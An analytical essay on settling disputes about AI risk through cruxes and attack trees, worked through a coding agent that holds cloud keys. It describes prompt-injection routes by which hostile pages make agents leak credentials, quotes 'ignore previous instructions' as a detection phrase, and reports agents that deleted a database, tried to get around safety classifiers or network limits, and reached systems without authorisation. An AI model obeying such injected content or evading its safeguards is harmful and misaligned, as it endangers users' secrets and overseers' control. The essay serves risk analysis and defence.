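Opponents who don't trust each other's judgement may still agree on a test. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Before anyone knows the result, each side states what it expects and how its view would change.

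A good question for this purpose is called a crux. Its value depends on how likely each answer is and how far each would move someone. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, illustrate this with a worried expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25%. The expert thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and would lower the estimate to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of the two outcomes is still 25%:

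0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

An expert's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If they expect the evidence to lower their estimate, they should lower it now. This rule also stops experts from naming only observations that would strengthen their view, because if one answer would make them more confident, another has to make them less so.

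Rosenberg and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, used adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were all experts in the field, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by members of the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

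A sceptical group and a worried group forecast whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. After they debated, the sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Even some of that movement had little to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

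Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The best crux for narrowing it was whether, before 2030, METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would have become more worried if this happened, and the other group less worried if it didn't. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to only about 21.5. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated, made poor cruxes.

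The groups agreed more about longer periods. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics' median probability for a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, and the worried group around 2045. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction.

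The twenty-two forecasters were chosen because they disagreed, so they can't represent experts in general, and they made their forecasts before programming agents came into wide use. Small changes in belief may also be normal in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

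### What later forecasts added

Knowing which group forecasts better would help in choosing between their estimates. Participants in the institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, also answered questions about the near future. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so neither group's record is yet a reason to prefer its view of 2100. Accuracy over three years may also be a poor guide to accuracy over seventy-five.

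Experts and superforecasters differ less in more recent forecasts of smaller harms. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The survey suggests that people who are far apart on extinction can be close on the sort of harm that practitioners and security researchers argue about. It doesn't show that the sceptics changed their minds, because the respondents weren't the 22 people from 2023.

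Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert in the same survey predicted they would be $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI publishes this figure regularly, so anyone can check the forecasts along the way and see who was overconfident. The figure includes all reported cybercrime, though, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't show how much of the losses agents had caused.

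### Objections to numbers from experts

Nobody can properly check an estimate of something that has hardly ever happened. Attackers publish little about their work, as Murray and colleagues point out in the ransomware study, and what they do publish is mostly about their successes. Victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. Calibration questions help only if people who do well on questions with known answers also do well on the unknown one, and someone who predicts testers' behaviour well might be bad at predicting criminals' behaviour. Still, people already act on unchecked guesses when they decide whether to give an agent their email password, and a written estimate with reasons is easier to criticise than an unstated one.

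Attackers also adapt, which can suddenly make last year's success rate a poor guide. Murray and colleagues accept that cybercrime changes quickly, and their models also leave out how defenders might respond. Experts can partly address this by making estimates for a named product over a short period, with separate figures for attackers who have found a reliable method and those who haven't. They would then need to repeat the exercise after every major change, which may become affordable with simulated panels sooner than with human ones.

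Numbers can also look more exact than they are. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and they concede that asking for a central value and a range is a poor way to capture rare catastrophes. They suggest that a decision-maker might prefer the probability that losses will exceed some amount. They still publish figures so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree. The malware pilot supports this reasoning, because the two groups gave estimates of 38% and 70%, a difference that could have gone unnoticed if both had just said "likely".

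Whoever chooses the experts strongly influences the estimate. *Forecasting* notes that real experts are hard to identify, and in the debate over agents, who counts as an expert is itself disputed. A panel could draw on vendors' engineers for their knowledge of the products, or on security researchers who attack those products professionally for their knowledge of the attacks. Including both groups and publishing their estimates separately would at least show readers how much the selection matters. Rosenberg and colleagues did this, and a single average would have hidden their main result.

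Experts can also answer questions that no future event will settle. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, asked 272 experts to rate who was responsible for AI risks as well as how severe the harm might be. For responsibility, it counted answers as a consensus only if at least 90% were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. If a panel reached that level of agreement on whether Anthropic or the developers of products built on MCP should prevent misuse, the result would show what those experts think is fair. Later events couldn't prove it wrong, as they could a forecast of next year's thefts.

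## A worked example: one disagreement taken through the methods

Suppose a developer works on a laptop with a coding agent that reads web pages and has access to the keys to the employer's cloud account. The developer calls the risk of the keys being stolen negligible, while a security researcher at the same company calls it unacceptable. The figures for this laptop, including both people's estimates, are illustrative, but those from named tests and studies are real.

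### The system, the loss and the tree

The two first agree to discuss one laptop over one year and 500 sessions, where a session is one task from request to result. The agent runs without a sandbox. They put the loss at $200,000, which covers the computing a thief would charge to the account and the clean-up afterwards. They also write down the assumption that nobody is targeting this practitioner in particular, which would reveal the mismatch if the researcher had been picturing a well-known software maintainer.

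Their attack tree has one branch:

- A stranger gets the cloud keys (AND):
  - the agent opens hostile content during a session;
  - the content causes the keys to leave the laptop.

Their wording of the last step is broad enough to cover Rehberger's attack on auto mode as well as attacks in which the agent obeys a hidden instruction. As Willison describes Rehberger's attack, Claude Code downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran code that used a standard part of Python, but failed to detect that this would also load an attacker's file from the archive.

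### Two sets of estimates

Each of them writes down estimates privately before seeing the other's. Multiplying along the branch gives the expected number of thefts, and multiplying that by $200,000 gives the expected loss:

| | Practitioner | Researcher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that meet hostile content | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance that the content succeeds | 0.5% | 50% | 100 |
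| Expected thefts a year | 0.000025 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $5 | $50,000 | 10,000 |

The practitioner expects one theft every 40,000 years and the researcher expects one every four years, so it is reasonable for the practitioner to call the risk negligible and for the researcher to call it unacceptable. Their figures differ by a factor of 10,000 because they differ by a factor of 100 on each of two estimates. If they agreed on either estimate, the gap would shrink to a factor of 100.

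Averaging the two estimates would be a poor substitute for investigating. The ordinary average of $5 and $50,000 is about $25,000, which is half the researcher's estimate but 5,000 times the developer's. The geometric mean, which differs from each estimate by the same ratio, is $500. Nothing about the laptop favours one kind of average over the other.

### Evidence on whether an attack succeeds

Attack tests give evidence about the chance of success, and both people could cite the same test. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended thinking on, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, which is close to the practitioner's figure. But the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third, which is much closer to the researcher's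 figure. Against the older Opus 4.8 without extended thinking, it succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40.

So the two may have been estimating different things. The practitioner's 0.5% is about right for a single attempt, while the researcher's 50% is closer to the chance that a persistent attacker eventually finds something that works. A hostile page usually gets one attempt per session, which favours the practitioner's estimate, but an attacker can practise beforehand and publish only a version that works.

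Anthropic calls its test deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't know the set-up they are attacking and are more likely to be caught if they keep trying. That argument is fair for a company's private system but weaker for a coding agent that anyone can install and practise on, although the vendor may notice the attempts.

The practitioner and the researcher can deal with this by asking what share of hostile pages carry an attack that someone has already refined against this agent. Suppose they agree that refined attacks work 50% of the time and crude ones 0.5%, and that a tenth of hostile pages carry refined ones. The overall chance of success is then

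0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 5.45%.

The practitioner's expected loss rises to about $55 a year and the researcher's falls to about $5,450. The estimates still differ by a factor of 100, but now only because the practitioner and the researcher disagree about how often the agent encounters hostile content.

There is some evidence for both success rates. For refined attacks, Willison reports Rehberger's claim that the most successful version of Rehberger's attack works 80% of the time. For crude ones, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) took 100 injected instructions from real web pages and tested whether 13 models followed them when asked to summarise the pages. Closed models, such as OpenAI's, followed the instruction in 0.6% of trials, and small open models did so in 4.2%. The models were only summarising text, without tools or keys, so the 0.6% is a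 rough guide at best.

The share of attacks that are refined depends on what attackers are doing, so it can't be measured by testing a model. Google searched an archive of the public web and found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, most of them unsophisticated. It saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. For now, assuming that a tenth of attacks are refined seems generous to the researcher.

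### Evidence on how often an agent meets hostile content

Attack tests can't show how often the agent will meet hostile content, because the testers supply it. Khodayari and colleagues came closer to measuring this by searching about half of a public web archive from October 2025. They found injected instructions on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion addresses, or about 1 in 124,000.

That rate is per page, so it can't be compared directly with the practitioner's estimate of 1 in 100,000 sessions, though the numbers are similar. If a session opens 20 pages, and they resemble the archive, about 1 session in 6,200 would include a page with an injection.

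However, hardly any of these injections were written to steal keys. Many told AI systems to produce nonsense or not to reuse the site's content. Of the 15,387 injections the team confirmed in the archive and two other sources, four were written to obtain secrets. Even if all four came from the archive, that is 1 page in 300 million, or about 1 session in 15 million. By this measure, the practitioner's estimate is 150 times too high.

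The true rate is probably higher than the search suggests. The team looked for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would miss new wordings, attacks in most other languages, and attacks like Rehberger's that may not need such a phrase. It would also miss pages that show hostile text only to agents. Coding agents also read bug reports and package documentation rather than a random sample of the web, and someone who wants cloud keys has good reason to plant an attack there, as the Cline case showed.

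Still, the rate would have to be 15,000 times higher to reach the researcher's 1 in 1,000, and it is up to the researcher to explain where those attacks are. Growth alone doesn't explain the gap. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, and at that pace a hundredfold increase would take about four years. The pace could pick up, because criminals have begun trying to make money this way. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

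Incident records provide another check. If 10,000 people had laptops like this one, the researcher's figures would imply 2,500 thefts a year, costing $500 million, while the practitioner's would imply one theft every four years. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP again ranked prompt injection first among dangers for language models. That ranking doesn't give a rate, but the "limited incidents" in the headline are hard to reconcile with the researcher's figures for ordinary laptops. Unreported thefts could explain part of the difference, but there would have to be a great many of them.

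Monitoring real traffic would provide the most direct evidence. The practitioner's own record can't provide it, because ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 3,000 clean sessions, or six years of this person's work. A company with 200 such developers has 100,000 sessions a year. The practitioner would expect hostile content in one of them, and the researcher would expect it in 100. Even a monitor that missed half the hostile pages would show fairly clearly whose estimate was closer, provided someone checked the pages it flagged. Vendors that already scan what their agents read could publish such a count for far more sessions.

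### Removing the credentials, and the price

Even if neither of them changes their mind, the practitioner could move the agent into a container that holds the project but no cloud keys, and deploy finished work by hand. There would then be no keys for a hostile page to take, so the expected loss from this branch would fall to zero under both sets of estimates, a saving of $5 by the practitioner's figures and $50,000 by the researcher's. If the change cost nothing, they could agree to make it even though their estimates of the expected loss differ by a factor of 10,000.

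But if the container takes three hours a year to maintain and an hour of the practitioner's time is worth $100, it costs $300 a year. The practitioner can reasonably refuse to spend that much to save $5.

Knowing the price makes the disagreement easier to resolve, because the practitioner and the researcher now only have to agree on whether the risk is high enough for the container to pay for itself. It is if the expected number of thefts is above 0.0015 a year, since 0.0015 × $200,000 = $300. The practitioner's estimate is a sixtieth of that threshold, and the researcher's is more than 160 times the threshold.

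The practitioner should also allow for being wrong. Someone who gives the researcher's figures even a 1% chance of being right should expect to lose about $500 a year, which is more than the container costs. But a practitioner who accepts that chance doesn't really estimate the loss at $5, because an honest estimate already includes the chance of error.

### A branch with no attacker

The agent could also misuse the keys without an attacker, for example by deleting a live database, as happened at PocketOS. The two add this to the tree as a second route to a loss and put the damage at $50,000. The practitioner expects one such accident in 50,000 sessions, or 0.01 a year, for an expected loss of $500 a year. The researcher expects one in 10,000 sessions, or 0.05 a year, for $2,500. Their estimates differ by only a factor of five, perhaps because both have watched agents make mistakes.

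There is little published evidence on this branch. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, all to finish the user's task. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). If a session has 50 completions, that could still mean up to 2.5 attempts a year on this laptop. Most would presumably do no damage, but the figure excludes honest mistakes.

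Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. These happened during tests of hacking ability, so they don't show how often such incidents occur in ordinary programming.

Adding the new branch raises the practitioner's expected loss to $505 a year, so the practitioner now agrees with the researcher that the container is worth $300.

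That agreement could fall apart again if they consider another option. Suppose a backup that the agent can't reach costs $100 a year and would reduce the damage from an accident to $5,000. It does nothing about theft. These are the yearly costs of each choice, including the expected losses that remain:

| | Practitioner's figures | Researcher's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $505 | $52,500 |
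| Keep a separate backup | $155 | $50,350 |
| Remove the credentials | $300 | $300 |

The backup is the best choice by the practitioner's figures but hardly better than doing nothing by the researcher's. The argument is now about $145 a year, the difference between the backup and the container by the practitioner's figures, and the company's security team could simply pay it.

### A dispute about responsibility

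The procedure works less well when people disagree about who ought to act. The MCP dispute is a good test because both sides accept how the attack works. Suppose OX Security and Anthropic also agreed on the following estimates, which are again invented. A warning setting in the shared code would prevent 20 break-ins a year at $50,000 each, saving $1 million, and would cost $300,000 in broken products and support. Protecting each product separately would prevent the same break-ins for $600,000.

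Both sides would then know that prevention is worth the money and that changing the shared code is cheaper. If the setting had turned out to prevent only two break-ins a year, then regardless of what anyone called the design, OX Security would have had a much weaker case.

They could still disagree about who should pay, and better estimates wouldn't settle it. One might think the duty belongs to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which is Anthropic, while the other thinks it belongs to whoever made the mistake, which is the developers of the products, even at twice the price.

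One way to recognise this kind of disagreement is to ask each person what figure would change their answer. The person who cares about cheap prevention would change theirs if protecting the products separately cost less. The person who blames the product developers may be unable to name any figure, in which case more research on break-ins won't help.

The same question comes up with the laptop. The employer would bear the $200,000 loss, while the practitioner has to maintain the container and deploy by hand. The tree can show that the container is worth $300 to the company, but it doesn't determine whether the practitioner should have to find the three hours or the employer should set them aside.

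### A one-page record

Two people could record all of this on one page. For the laptop, it might look like this:

| Entry | Laptop example |
|---|---|
| System and period | One laptop, 500 sessions in a year, with the agent, model version and settings named |
| Losses, and who bears them | Theft $200,000, accident $50,000, both borne by the employer |
| Assumptions | No sandbox, and nobody targeting this practitioner |
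| Routes to a loss | Hostile content gets the keys out, or the agent misuses them by itself |
| Private estimates for theft | Practitioner: 1 session in 100,000, then 0.5%. Researcher: 1 in 1,000, then 50% |
| Private estimates for accidents | Practitioner: 1 session in 50,000. Researcher: 1 in 10,000 |
| Largest gaps | A factor of 100 on meeting hostile content and another on success |
| Result that would change a mind | In 100,000 monitored sessions, fewer than 10 with hostile content would lower the researcher's estimate to below 1 in 10,000. Ten or more would raise the practitioner's to at least that |
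| Actions and prices | Container without keys $300, separate backup $100 |
| Questions for a decision, not a forecast | Whose time and budget pay for the container |
| Review | When the model or the agent's permissions change, and after six months at the latest |

Each estimate should also have a lowest and highest plausible value. Before anyone collects the data, the developer and the researcher should each write down what result would change their mind.

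The page needs a model version because success rates go out of date quickly. Without extended thinking, 17.44% of the attempts in Gray Swan's coding test succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.41% against Opus 5. Two months after Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported similar or better results on every prompt injection evaluation it covered. A researcher who based the 50% on last year's model should lower it, and a practitioner who switches to a cheaper, weaker model should raise the 0.5%.
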